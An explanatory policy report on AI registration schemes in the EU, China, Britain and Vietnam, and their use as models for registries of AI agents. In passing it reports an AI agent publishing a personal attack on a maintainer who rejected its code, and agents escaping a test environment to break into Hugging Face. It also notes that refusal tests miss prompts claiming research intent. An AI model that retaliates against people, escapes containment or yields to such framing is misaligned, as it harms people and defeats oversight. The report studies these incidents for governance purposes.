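# AI registration databases as templates for registries of AI agents

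## What an AI register does, and why agents raise the question

An AI register is an organised set of records that an authority keeps, or has someone else keep, about AI models, systems or agents, or about the companies that supply them. China requires companies to file certain algorithms with its internet regulator, the European Union has passed a law requiring a database of high-risk AI systems, and British government departments publish records of the algorithmic tools they use. In 2026 lawmakers and researchers in several countries proposed registers for AI agents too.

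Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, defines registration as a formal requirement that a person, company, property or type of product be known to a government agency before taking part lawfully in a jurisdiction. The practice is much older than computing. The Qin dynasty in China imposed legal surnames from the fourth century BCE, and early states drew up official maps of land to know whom to tax. Modern states register companies, doctors, cars, pesticides and securities offerings. Hadfield uses James Scott's term "legibility" for what registration gives the state, which is the ability to see what it intends to govern.

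### Models, systems, agents and the people behind them

An AI model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs, such as the large language model behind a chatbot. An AI system is a usable product built around one or more models, such as a recruitment tool that ranks job applications. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system with some level of autonomy that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

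An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, accounts or other software. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) gives an example from Estonia's economy minister of software that searches websites for a cheaper flight, chooses a seat and buys the ticket. A chatbot that only recommends the flight is not an agent in this sense, but it may become one once its user connects it to a credit card.

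The provider is whoever develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under their own name. For the recruitment tool, that is the software company. The deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority, such as a supermarket chain that shortlists cashiers with it. EU law excludes from the definition of deployer anyone who uses a system for a personal, non-professional activity. This exclusion hardly matters for recruitment software but may matter a good deal for agents, which a hobbyist can run from a spare computer.

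### Five things that people call registration

The word covers arrangements that ask very different things of people.

| Form | What people must do | May they go ahead before an authority answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Public list | Write an entry and publish it where anyone can read it | Yes |
| Filing | Submit documents to a regulator and receive a number | It depends on the law; in China, no |
| Notification | Tell an authority that a model or system exists | Yes |
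| Licence | Meet a standard and obtain permission | No |
| Internal inventory | List the organisation's own systems for its own managers | Yes, since no authority takes part |

In Britain, central government departments must publish a record, in a public register, of any algorithmic tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions affecting it (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026, *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*). Nobody outside the department checks the record, and a department that publishes nothing may still use the tool. A notification rule requires less writing. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which the next administration repealed in January 2025, required developers to tell the government when they were training a model above a set size.

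An internal inventory is usually a matter of good management. The AI risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, includes mechanisms to inventory AI systems. For agents, *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) recommends that even small companies have a register, a named business owner and technical owner, a statement of purpose, a permission model, an audit trail and a kill switch.

A scheme's official name is a poor guide to which form it takes. Pi and colleagues class China's filing as pre-market approval, because a company that launches a covered service without a filing number breaks the law. By contrast, makers of American medical devices must register every year with the FDA, the US medicines and devices regulator, but an entry in its database does not mean approval, clearance or authorisation. A company that uses its registration to suggest official approval is guilty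 of misbranding under the rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Misbranding by reference to establishment registration or to registration number*.

The same confusion could easily arise with agents. In a summary, the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) promises a federal "registry of trusted, secure AI agents", but according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the resulting bill, the AI AGENT Act, has providers certify that they comply. A shopper who sees "trusted" may well assume that an official has tested the agent.

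### Five jobs, with different data and different readers

Governments have at least five uses for a register, and an entry that serves one of them can be nearly worthless for another.

The most modest use of a register is to count what exists. Officials and researchers can learn how many systems there are and who makes them from entries with very little detail, as long as each entry describes the same kind of thing. China's published lists give little beyond each algorithm's name, category, company, product and purpose, but that was enough for Pi and colleagues to find that 76% of registrants had entered only one algorithm.

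Getting a complete count is harder. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability*, compared 8,368 records of government AI from 72 countries and searched for the same systems in different sources. The Dutch national register held 1,507 records and a European collection held 168 for the Netherlands, but Das and Guha could match only nine between the two. Differences in naming and translation probably hid some matches, but even if all 168 matched, the European collection would still lack almost nine-tenths of the Dutch register. Das and Guha conclude that nobody should read a register as a census.

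A register that names a responsible party can be short, but it must be accurate. Each entry needs a legal name, an address where court papers will reach someone, and an identifier that connects both to the thing that caused the harm. Company registers already do this. As Hadfield points out, a person with a claim against a company does not have to track down its shareholders, because the public record gives the name and address of someone who must accept legal documents. Customers, trading partners, injured parties and courts read these entries, often after something has gone wrong.

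Members of the public need a plain account of what a system does to them and how they can object. Existing registers are poor at providing this. Every register that Das and Guha compared had fields for the system's name and the responsible organisation, but only two had fields for risks and only one, the US federal inventory, for appeals. That inventory covered 21 of the 23 kinds of information they looked for, but on average only 54.9% of the available fields in its records were filled in. British entries can be detailed. The record for a police tool that grades the risk of further domestic abuse lists its data sources and 46 risk factors, although Pi and colleagues found that a promised impact assessment was still missing in 2025.

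Inspectors have to decide where to look, so they want the information that companies least like to publish, such as test results, training data and known dangers. Hadfield's proposal for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) would therefore keep disclosures confidential to the government, much as tax authorities see commercial details that competitors do not. These disclosures only help if inspectors can use them, and Pi and colleagues are unsure whether the Chinese authorities can fully verify the technical submissions they demand.

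To control entry to a market, a register needs to hold little more than each system's registration number and whether it is currently valid. Some Chinese app stores already ask for a registration number before they list a new app. Hadfield would put a similar duty on commercial buyers of frontier models. Buyers who failed to check registration would face penalties, as employers do if they fail to check that a new employee may work in the country. The government could then stop a model's deployment quickly by suspending its registration, which Hadfield calls an "off-switch". But buyers would need a way to check the status continually, perhaps every time their software calls the model, and a list that officials publish every few months cannot provide that.

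### Why agents

A rejected job applicant may never learn which software ranked the applications, but knows which employer to complain to. Agents, however, often act on shops, code repositories and other services whose owners did not choose the agent and may have no contract with its provider. Those owners can see what an account does but may not know whose it is.

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a 1,100-word attack on the character of Scott Shambaugh, who had rejected its code. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. According to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent's operator eventually came forward, but only anonymously. The operator had given the agent its own accounts and switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything it was doing. Shambaugh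 puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the piece without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent.

A register could not have shown which of these was true. It could have provided the operator's name, but only if the operator had registered and GitHub, the site where the agent worked, had required proof of registration. People who want to stay anonymous will not register voluntarily. The operator described the episode as a social experiment, so EU law probably would not count this person as a deployer.

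Agents from a large company can also be hard to trace. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, announced that a swarm of agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. Five days later, OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) worry about future cases in which a malicious operator hides its involvement, or an agent runs with no human behind it, and the victims have no recourse. They propose that agents carry an identifier that, like a licence plate, means little to a passer-by but lets a registry trace the agent to a legally responsible person. The idea is reasonable, but the incident is a weak argument for registering products, because OpenAI's agents were still in testing and a register of agents on the market would probably have had no entry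 for them.

Even if the user who sent out an agent is responsible for what it does, a shop or regulator still has to find that user. Hadfield therefore calls it "glib" to argue that user responsibility makes registration unnecessary. In mid-2025, finding the user was fairly easy because agents such as OpenAI's Operator could not buy groceries until the user had typed in a name and card details, but AI companies are trying to remove that step.

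It is also hard to decide what "the agent" is. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reduce the legal problem to the question "Which AI Did It?" They observe that agents can copy themselves, split and merge, and that what looks like one agent is often several running instances of different models.

Identification also carries risks. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) warns that platforms have a record of exploiting the identities people disclose, and that an agent whose owner is always visible would give platforms more power to do so. This objection would rule out a register only if the register had to show the owner to everyone, which the licence-plate design tries to avoid.

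Some governments have begun planning ways to identify AI agents. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Estonia has drafted a code that would link an agent to a person, and Chinese guidance calls for a central platform where anyone dealing with an agent could look up its developer and declared capabilities.

### The test for carrying a feature over

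Designers of such a register can borrow from three kinds of existing or proposed rules. The EU bases registration on the risk of a system's use, so a provider must register a system intended for a listed sensitive area such as recruitment. China bases it on influence over the public and requires a filing for services that could shape opinion or mobilise people. Rules for frontier models are based on capability and require a developer to notify an authority once a model passes a threshold, usually set by the amount of computation used to train it.

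All of these depend on the registered thing staying the same long enough for a person to describe it. *AgentHub* (2025), a design for a registry through which developers would share agents, lists how agents differ from ordinary software packages and models: they act autonomously, combine tools as they go, change over time and can operate at scale. These differences raise the question of whether each part of a regime, including the trigger, the contents of an entry, the checks, the readers, the updates and the penalties, still works when the registered thing is an agent.

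Some parts of a registration law can suit agents better than others. A company's legal name and address are probably as useful in an agent's entry as in a recruitment tool's. The EU's rule for which systems must register looks less promising, because *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) estimates that most agents fall outside the list of sensitive uses. A written description of an agent's behavior may be out of date by the next morning. For example, the instruction file that gave the agent MJ Rathbun its personality ended by telling the agent that it could change the file.

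## The European Union's database of high-risk AI systems

The EU AI Act of 2024 requires the European Commission to build a central database of high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, or because its provider intends it for one of the sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act. Only the Annex III systems go into the database. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, gives the examples of software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates borrowers. When the Commission first proposed the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

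The Act has no separate category for AI agents. The European Commission said in answers to companies' questions that the rules for AI systems apply to agents. An agent that ranks job applicants would therefore need an entry in the database, like any other recruitment tool.

### From classification to a city's own entry

Suppose a software company in Tallinn makes a tool that scores job applications, and the city of Antwerp buys it to help hire clerks. The company first classifies the tool itself under Article 6, without needing an official to agree. The classification depends on the tool's intended purpose. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as the use the company describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, so the tool is high-risk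 unless the company can rely on an exemption in Article 6(3).

That exemption is for systems that belong to a listed area but pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider can use it if the system meets any one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- it looks for patterns in people's past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human review;
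- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for instance to predict how well they will do a job. A tool that scores applicants more or less does this, so the Tallinn company has to treat its tool as high-risk. A rival whose software only converts CVs into a common format could probably use the exemption.

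The company must then register itself and the tool before it puts the tool on the EU market, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 49* sets out. A company based outside the EU can leave this to its authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU that acts on its behalf. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the database, a company first registers as a provider and proves its identity, with documents that vary between member states. It then fills in an online form for each high-risk system and supplies the instructions for use and an EU declaration of conformity. In the declaration, the company states that the tool meets the Act's requirements and takes responsibility for that statement.

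Before Antwerp starts using the tool, the city must also register by giving its own details, selecting the company's entry and recording that it uses the system. If a public authority cannot find a high-risk system in the database, Article 26 of the Act requires it not to use the system and to inform the provider or distributor. Registration is therefore an access condition for sales to public bodies, much like the check that Hadfield proposes for commercial buyers of frontier models. The Commission does not have to monitor every sale, because the buyer has its own reason to check the database.

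Private employers have no such duties. A supermarket chain could shortlist cashiers with the same tool without registering its use, so a rejected applicant could find the tool in the database but not a record that the supermarket used it. The European Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database* promises "a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU", which overstates what the database will cover. It will show which listed systems companies offer and which of them public bodies use, but it will contain very little information about use in the private sector, where most hiring takes place.

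Some other systems will be missing from the database or hidden from the public. Companies must register safety components of critical infrastructure, such as software that helps run a water supply, with national authorities instead. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a part of the database that is closed to the public. Under the European Commission's *Article 71*, other entries must be public, easy to navigate and machine-readable. The exception is entries on high-risk systems that companies are still testing in real-world conditions, which only authorities can read unless the company agrees to publish them.

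### What the entries contain

Annex VIII of the Act lists the information that each registrant must submit and keep up to date. Section A is for providers of high-risk systems. The table follows the European Commission's *Annex VIII* as it has stood since July 2026 and gives the Tallinn company's likely answers.

| Point | What the provider enters | The recruitment tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider's name, address and contact details | The company in Tallinn |
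| 2 | The same details for anyone who submits the entry on its behalf | A law firm, if the company uses one |
| 3 | The same details for an authorised representative | Blank, since the company is in the EU |
| 4 | Trade name and any other reference that makes the system identifiable and traceable | A product name, perhaps with a version number |
| 5 | Intended purpose, and the components and functions that the system supports | Scoring job applications for recruiters |
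| 6 | A basic description of the data it uses and its operating logic | Compares CVs with the job description and gives a score |
| 7 | Status: on the market or in service, withdrawn, or recalled | On the market |
| 8 | Details of a certificate from an outside assessor | Blank |
| 9 | A scan of that certificate | Blank |
| 10 | Member states where the system is available | Estonia and Belgium |
| 11 | A copy of the EU declaration of conformity | The company's own signed declaration |
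| 12 | Electronic instructions for use | The manual |
| 13 | A link to more information (optional) | The product's web page |

Points 8 and 9 are blank because a recruitment tool doesn't need a certificate from a notified body, the Act's term for an outside testing organisation that a member state has authorised. According to the Commission's instructions for registrants, only certain biometric systems need one. The company that makes a recruitment tool does its own assessment, so the whole entry is self-attested.

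The instructions for use, at point 12, may be the most useful part of the entry. Article 13 of the Act requires them to cover a system's accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm, and the arrangements for human oversight. Like most of the registers that Das and Guha compared, the EU form has no field for risks, so readers have to look for them in the instructions, and comparing the risks of several recruitment tools would mean reading the instructions for each one.

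Public deployers fill in Section C. Antwerp would enter its own contact details, those of the person submitting the form, and a link to the company's entry. It would also summarize its assessment of the tool's effects on fundamental rights, such as the risk of discrimination against some applicants, and its data protection assessment, if data protection law requires one. Applicants to the city would probably most want to read these summaries, because they cover the city's use of the tool rather than the product in general. The form has no field for the jobs in question, the date the city began using the tool, or how to challenge a result.

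The link between the two entries is well designed. The company describes the product once, and each public body that uses it adds a short entry of its own. If the entries are accurate, anyone can find every public body registered as using a faulty tool. The same arrangement would work fairly well for an agent that one company builds and many organisations deploy.

The database's contents would suit a registry of agents less well. Annex VIII has no field for the AI model inside a system. If researchers discovered that a widely used language model marked down applicants with foreign names, nobody could search the database for the recruitment tools that depend on it. Providers also do not have to list the tools a system can call or the permissions it holds. If Antwerp let the software send rejection letters from the city's email account, the software would go from an aid for recruiters to something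 close to an agent. Yet the company's entry would stay the same, and the city's would change only if the city revised one of its assessments.

Annex VIII also has no version history. Registrants must keep their information current, but they do not have to preserve what they wrote before. An applicant who looks up the tool a year after a rejection may therefore read about software that did not exist at the time. (When a change is large enough to require a new assessment is a separate matter, which the Act deals with under the term "substantial modification".)

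Providers must record some of the missing facts in their technical documentation. Annex IV requires it to include the system's version and details of any pre-trained systems or tools from other companies. Providers keep this documentation and show it to authorities on request. Legislators who wanted the same facts in an agent's public entry could base the entry's questions on Annex IV.

The 2026 amendments mention agents once, in a new Annex XIV that contains a code for emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI". Authorities will use the code to record which notified bodies are competent to assess which kinds of system. Lawmakers did not add the code to the registration form, so users of the database will have no reliable way to identify agents.

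### The dispute over exempted systems

The maker of the CV converter must also register, even though it has concluded that its product is not high-risk. This duty is in Article 49(2) and was nearly removed. On 19 November 2025, the Commission presented a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, as IAPP's *A view from Brussels* recounts. One amendment would still have required providers relying on the Article 6(3) exemption to assess their own systems, but not to enter them in the database. The Commission's reason was cost, and it described the change as a lighter burden for systems that do low-risk tasks in high-risk areas.

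Two EU data protection authorities advised against the proposal: the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. They argued that the change would undermine accountability and public trust, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*. Industry welcomed the proposal, while civil society groups and some legislators feared a loophole.

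The critics had the better case. A provider decides alone whether the exemption applies, and it has a financial incentive to claim it, since a high-risk system brings far more work than an exempted one. Some providers will claim it wrongly, by mistake or on purpose. Registration gives inspectors a list of everyone who has claimed the exemption, so they can start looking there. Without it, they would have to guess which companies to ask.

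In May 2026, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU provisionally agreed that providers would again have to register exempted systems, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* describes this as a reversal of earlier drafts. The final law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July. Its preamble, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, calls registering these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

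As a concession to the Commission, lawmakers shortened the form for exempted systems. The Omnibus deleted two of the nine points in the 2024 text of Annex VIII, Section B, which covers these systems. Point 7 was a short summary of why the provider considered the system not to be high-risk, and point 9 was the list of member states where the system was available. A provider now gives its contact details and those of anyone acting for it, the system's trade name, intended purpose and status, and the condition in Article 6(3) that the provider relies on.

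Dropping point 7 cannot have saved companies much work, because a provider must still document its full assessment before it sells the system and give the document to national authorities on request. Point 7 would only have required a summary of that document. Readers of the database lost more than companies gained. The CV converter's entry will show that the company relies on the condition about narrow procedural tasks, but it need not explain why the company thinks the condition applies. A journalist or a rejected applicant will have to infer the reason from the description of the system's intended purpose.

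The loss of point 9 is more awkward for officials, because a Belgian inspector, for example, will not be able to filter the exempted systems for those on sale in Belgium. The drafters also seem to have overlooked a cross-reference, because Article 49(4) still requires the information in point 9 for exempted systems in policing and migration.

### When the duty begins

The Omnibus also postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027. Most of the standards are still late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management.

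It is unclear whether the Omnibus also changed the date for the duty to register. It changed the date for Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's third chapter, but the duty is in Article 49, which is in Section 5. The Act's general starting date is 2 August 2026, and lawmakers did not set a different one for Article 49. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* records the duty as one that "formally remains applicable" from that day. Henning (2026) wrote in Euractiv's *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* that the unchanged article could imply that companies still had to register by 2 August.

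Other sources use the later date, 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, on its help site for the Act, give that date for the obligations on Annex III systems, without singling out registration. Secure Privacy (2026), a company that sells compliance software, says the registration deadline has moved to that date.

The later date is much easier to apply. Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in Section 1 and does not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027. A provider also has to upload a declaration that its system meets the requirements in Section 2, which do not apply yet either. A court might still hold that Article 49 has been in force since August 2026, but it would struggle to explain how a company should have complied, particularly as there was no database to register in.

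Henning reported on 28 July 2026 that the Commission would establish the database only in the second half of 2027. If it opens near the end of that period, providers may have a few weeks to register before the high-risk rules begin. Some compliance vendors say a registration portal opened in February 2026, but Henning's report, five months later, contradicts them. A site that the Commission has put online may have misled them. Its front page calls it the official database but also labels it "POC", for proof of concept.

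Many systems will be missing even after the database opens. Under the amended Article 111, the Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the starting date only if its design later changes significantly. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a company that sells a single copy in November 2027, before the starting date, can go on selling the same type and model without new obligations as long as the design stays the same. The MEP Sergey Lagodinsky warned in Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that companies would have an incentive to release their riskier systems early, since those carry the most obligations.

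Systems for public authorities are only temporarily exempt, because their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. If the Tallinn company started selling its tool before the rules took effect, the tool would still have to appear in the database because cities use it, while a similar tool for supermarkets might never appear.

### The penalty for not registering

A provider that fails to register a high-risk system faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower figure, and the Omnibus extended this relief to "small mid-caps", which are somewhat larger firms. The fine depends on Article 16, which lists registration among a provider's duties. That article is in one of the postponed sections, so a regulator would have trouble imposing the fine before December 2027, regardless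 of when Article 49 starts to apply.

Article 16 mentions only the registration of high-risk systems, so a company that failed to register an exempted one, such as its CV converter, would normally face whatever penalty its member state had chosen. The Omnibus made the rule stricter for some of the largest AI companies. The AI Office, part of the Commission, now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and it can apply the €15 million or 3% limit to a breach of any applicable provision of the Act. If OpenAI sold an agent that prepared job applications for review, claimed the exemption and did not register, it could face the higher fine. A small firm that built the same agent on OpenAI's model would answer to a national authority. The AI Office can also demand daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover from a company that ignores its decisions.

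A public authority such as Antwerp that does not register its use of a high-risk system breaches Article 26, which carries the same maximum fine. Antwerp would face less risk of a fine, however, because each member state decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined.

### Vietnam's register

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, which the National Assembly passed in December 2025 and which took effect on 1 March 2026, has a similar structure to the EU's AI Act. It divides systems into high, medium and low risk and provides for a national database of AI systems. Providers classify their own systems, as in the EU. Before a high-risk or medium-risk system goes into use, the provider must notify the Ministry of Science and Technology of the classification through an online portal. The medium tier includes systems that could mislead people who do not realise they are dealing with AI,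 so it may cover customer-service or shopping agents that fall outside the EU's list of sensitive uses. The law is weakest at the boundary with low risk, because a company that puts its agent in the lowest tier does not have to notify anyone, whereas a European provider that claims the Article 6(3) exemption must still register the system where inspectors can find it.

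## China's algorithm and generative AI filings

China requires registration based on a service's power to sway public opinion or mobilise people, while the EU goes by a list of sensitive uses, and the results are quite different. A Chinese employer that ran the Tallinn company's recruitment tool in its own personnel department would probably not have to file anything, because the public would never use the tool. A free app that writes birthday poems could need a filing in China, although nobody would have to enter it in the EU's database.

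The checks differ too. Chinese officials test a new chatbot themselves before giving the company a filing number, and they can keep the chatbot offline until its answers satisfy them.

### Three overlapping procedures

China's filing requirements began with rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022. Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, sort the covered algorithms into five types: those that generate content, personalise it, rank it, search and filter it, or make scheduling decisions. Short-video feeds and online shops' suggestions are both covered. In January 2023, rules on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated text, voices, images and virtual people, extended the filing requirement to companies that only supply the technology to other businesses. Baidu, for example, filed its Ernie model once for its consumer app and again for products it sells to companies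 (Bit Wise, *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*).

Chinese officials set up a second, much harder filing procedure for generative AI under the Interim Measures issued in July 2023. The text of the measures hardly seems to create a new procedure, since Article 17 requires providers to carry out a security assessment and follow the 2022 filing rules. In spring 2024, a Chinese lawyer explained to Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." A company with a public chatbot goes through both procedures. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call this a "dual filing" requirement in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

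Local registration is the lightest of the three. It is for applications that call a model which another company has already filed.

| Procedure | What it covers | Who decides | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Recommendation and deep synthesis algorithms | The national internet regulator | The company files within 10 working days of launch; the regulator then has 30 working days |
| Generative AI filing | Generative services for the public, usually on the company's own model | The national regulator, after a provincial review | Typically two to five months |
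| Local registration | Applications that call a filed model | The regulator's local office | Typically two to three months |

The figures in working days come from Articles 24 and 25 of the 2022 rules. The figures in months are Qian's estimates in *China's AI Landscape*, a study of more than 6,000 filing records up to November 2025.

### Who has to file

All three procedures apply to services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization". A 2018 regulation on security assessments defines these services mostly by example, including forums, chat rooms, short videos, live streams and mini-programs. It also covers any other service that lets the public express opinions or could mobilize people for a particular activity. Few services with a text box are clearly outside that definition, and Bit Wise reports that generative AI filing generally applies to every chatbot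 and image generator open to the public.

The Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. For example, a university can train a model for research without filing, and so can a bank that gives its staff an AI assistant. Foreign companies that serve the Chinese public are not exempt.

The line between public and private use is unclear. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) warned that selling only to businesses does not guarantee an exemption, because a business customer may use the product to answer questions from the public. A trial version can also count as a public service once enough people are testing it, as can a product that only adds a new interface to another company's model. Three years later, lawyers still thought companies were getting this wrong. Zhu and Lü (2026), in *企业AI备案了吗？*, describe firms that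 use outside models and agent tools to add generative functions to customer service, marketing and training, and say these firms often give too little thought to whether they may simply launch.

The filing requirement applies to services offered to the public, so it fits some agents poorly. Suppose a factory uses an agent to order spare parts from dozens of sellers' websites. The sellers may care a great deal about whose agent it is, but they are not its users. Because the factory is not offering the public a service, it would probably have nothing to file. If the factory put a chatbot on its website to answer questions about its products, it would probably have to register the chatbot.

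### A chatbot's route to a filing number

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained its own language model and wants to offer it to the public as a chatbot.

It would normally start with algorithm filing. The Guangzhou government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists four documents: a signed commitment, an account of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security, a security self-assessment, and the text the company proposes to publish. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found in the filing system's user manual that companies must also list their data sets but do not have to hand over their code. Bit Wise's lawyers described this stage as largely a formality.

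The company then prepares for generative AI filing, and most of its work goes into the security self-assessment. A national standard on basic security requirements, which took effect in November 2025, sets out what to test. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, by Bit Wise, explains the May 2024 draft, which is the source of the figures below. The draft lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers political risks, such as undermining national unity and social stability, and the second covers discrimination. The other three cover commercial violations, infringements of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. The standard is formally voluntary, but a company that ignored it would have trouble getting a filing number.

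Testing begins with the training data. The Hangzhou company must check each source before collecting from it, filter out illegal material, and sample what remains. It must also keep records of where the data came from, such as licences for open-source data and contracts for purchased data. Chinese industry analysts call this approach "safe in, safe out", on the theory that a model will not reproduce material that was never in its training data. The company looks for forbidden material using a keyword list, classification models and human monitors. The keyword list needs to cover only the political and discrimination risks.

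The company itself must also train the people who label data for the model, and tell them which labels are meant to make the model more capable and which are meant to make it safer.

Next the company tests the model's answers. It writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and checks that the model answers them safely. A second bank contains questions the model should refuse to answer, all about politics or discrimination, and the model must refuse more than 95% of them. The company must update both banks every month to keep up with changes in what the authorities want censored.

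The draft does not require anyone to try to trick the model. A chatbot could pass by refusing a direct question about the Tiananmen Square protests and still answer when a user claimed to be researching foreign misinformation. The question banks alone would not reveal this weakness, though other standards and the filters around commercial chatbots make it harder to exploit.

The company may do all this testing itself or hire an outside firm, but according to industry insiders almost nobody hires one. The company then sends the province's internet regulator its self-assessment report, service agreement, rules for labelling data, keyword list and test questions.

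Officials, or an agency working for them, also question the chatbot before it launches, using test accounts that the company must create. If officials dislike the answers, the company fine-tunes the model and they test it again. Nobody outside the regulator knows exactly what they ask, though everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected political content to matter most. Provinces may also differ in whether they test. Some of Bit Wise's sources said that provincial offices ran their own tests, while others said that they only passed the documents to Beijing. The Guangzhou guide confirms that the province sends the file to the national regulator, which completes the filing.

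The chatbot finally receives a number and is added to a public list, which doesn't include any of the test results. Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics company, has the number ZheJiang-CaiNiaoWuLiuDaMoXing-20240116. The number includes the province, the model's name and a date, but not the version that officials tested.

### Why a filing works as an approval

Two scholars disagree about whether registration differs much from licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that many AI companies now only had to register their security assessments with local offices instead of obtaining a licence. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators ran registration much like a licensing regime, because they accepted a registration only once they were satisfied that the model was safe.

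For public chatbots, Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan. Officials see the product before launch, and a company cannot lawfully offer it without their agreement. One lawyer said that a company cannot really fail, since it can always adjust its model and try again, but a start-up may still be adjusting after six months. Zhang's description better fits the older algorithm filing, and probably local registration today.

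The law's wording still matters because a true licensing law would normally tell applicants what standard they must meet and how to appeal a refusal. In China, the standard is officially only a recommendation, and provincial offices often ask for more than it specifies. NetEase, a technology company that helps others comply, advises clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of 2,000 and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%.

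Others no longer distinguish filing from approval. The state newspaper China Daily headlined its report *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026). Apple's case also shows that a filing can cover only some devices. The regulator listed Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, for use on iPhones in July 2026. It listed the features separately for tablets and laptops in November, according to EconoTimes' *Apple Intelligence Gains China Registration for Tablets and Laptops* (2026). Apple planned its first release, on iPhones only, for December.

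### The application built on top

Suppose a travel company in Chengdu builds a booking assistant on the Hangzhou chatbot. It pays for access to the model through an API, a connection that lets one program call another, and trains nothing itself. Although the assistant is a generative service for the public, the company can use local registration, which goes through the regulator's local office and takes perhaps two or three months. Once online, the assistant must display the name of the model it uses and the filing or launch number, prominently in the app or on its product page.

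Local registration does not reassess the model. This is sensible as long as the assistant only passes on the chatbot's answers, since the Hangzhou company has already documented the model's training data and refusal tests, and the Chengdu company has no such data to submit.

This arrangement is less sensible once the assistant can search airline websites, store a customer's card details and buy a ticket. The Chengdu company added those abilities, so the Hangzhou company's filing did not cover them. They also do not change which procedure applies, because that depends on whether an application directly calls a filed model. A local office may ask about payments or permissions, but the extensive testing was done earlier, on a chatbot, and examined what it would say.

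AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from a company that sells compliance services, says that anyone who fine-tunes a model needs a full generative AI filing. So if the Chengdu company trained the model on a few thousand of its own customer emails, it would have to go through the long procedure. If it instead gave the model new instructions and access to a payment system, it would still follow the short one, although this could change the assistant's behaviour far more.

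It is unclear which filing requirements apply to companies that run an unmodified open-source model on their own servers. AppInChina puts them under full filing, while Qian groups them with companies that use an API. The regulator's notices use the phrase calling a filed model "through an API or other means", which does not settle the question.

The model an application runs on can also change. Qian found that the records list families of models rather than versions, so a single entry for "DeepSeek" covers both V3 and R1. The draft standard calls for companies to repeat the whole security assessment after an important update, but gives little detail about which updates are important. An application may therefore run on a model that differs considerably from the one officials tested.

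Even so, the Chinese system has an advantage in linking applications to models, since the EU form has no field for the model inside a system. If researchers found a fault in the Hangzhou model, they could look for products that display its number.

### The count so far

The regulator publishes a notice about every two months. By the end of 2024, companies had filed 302 generative AI services and registered 105 applications, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that a year later the totals were 748 services and 435 applications.

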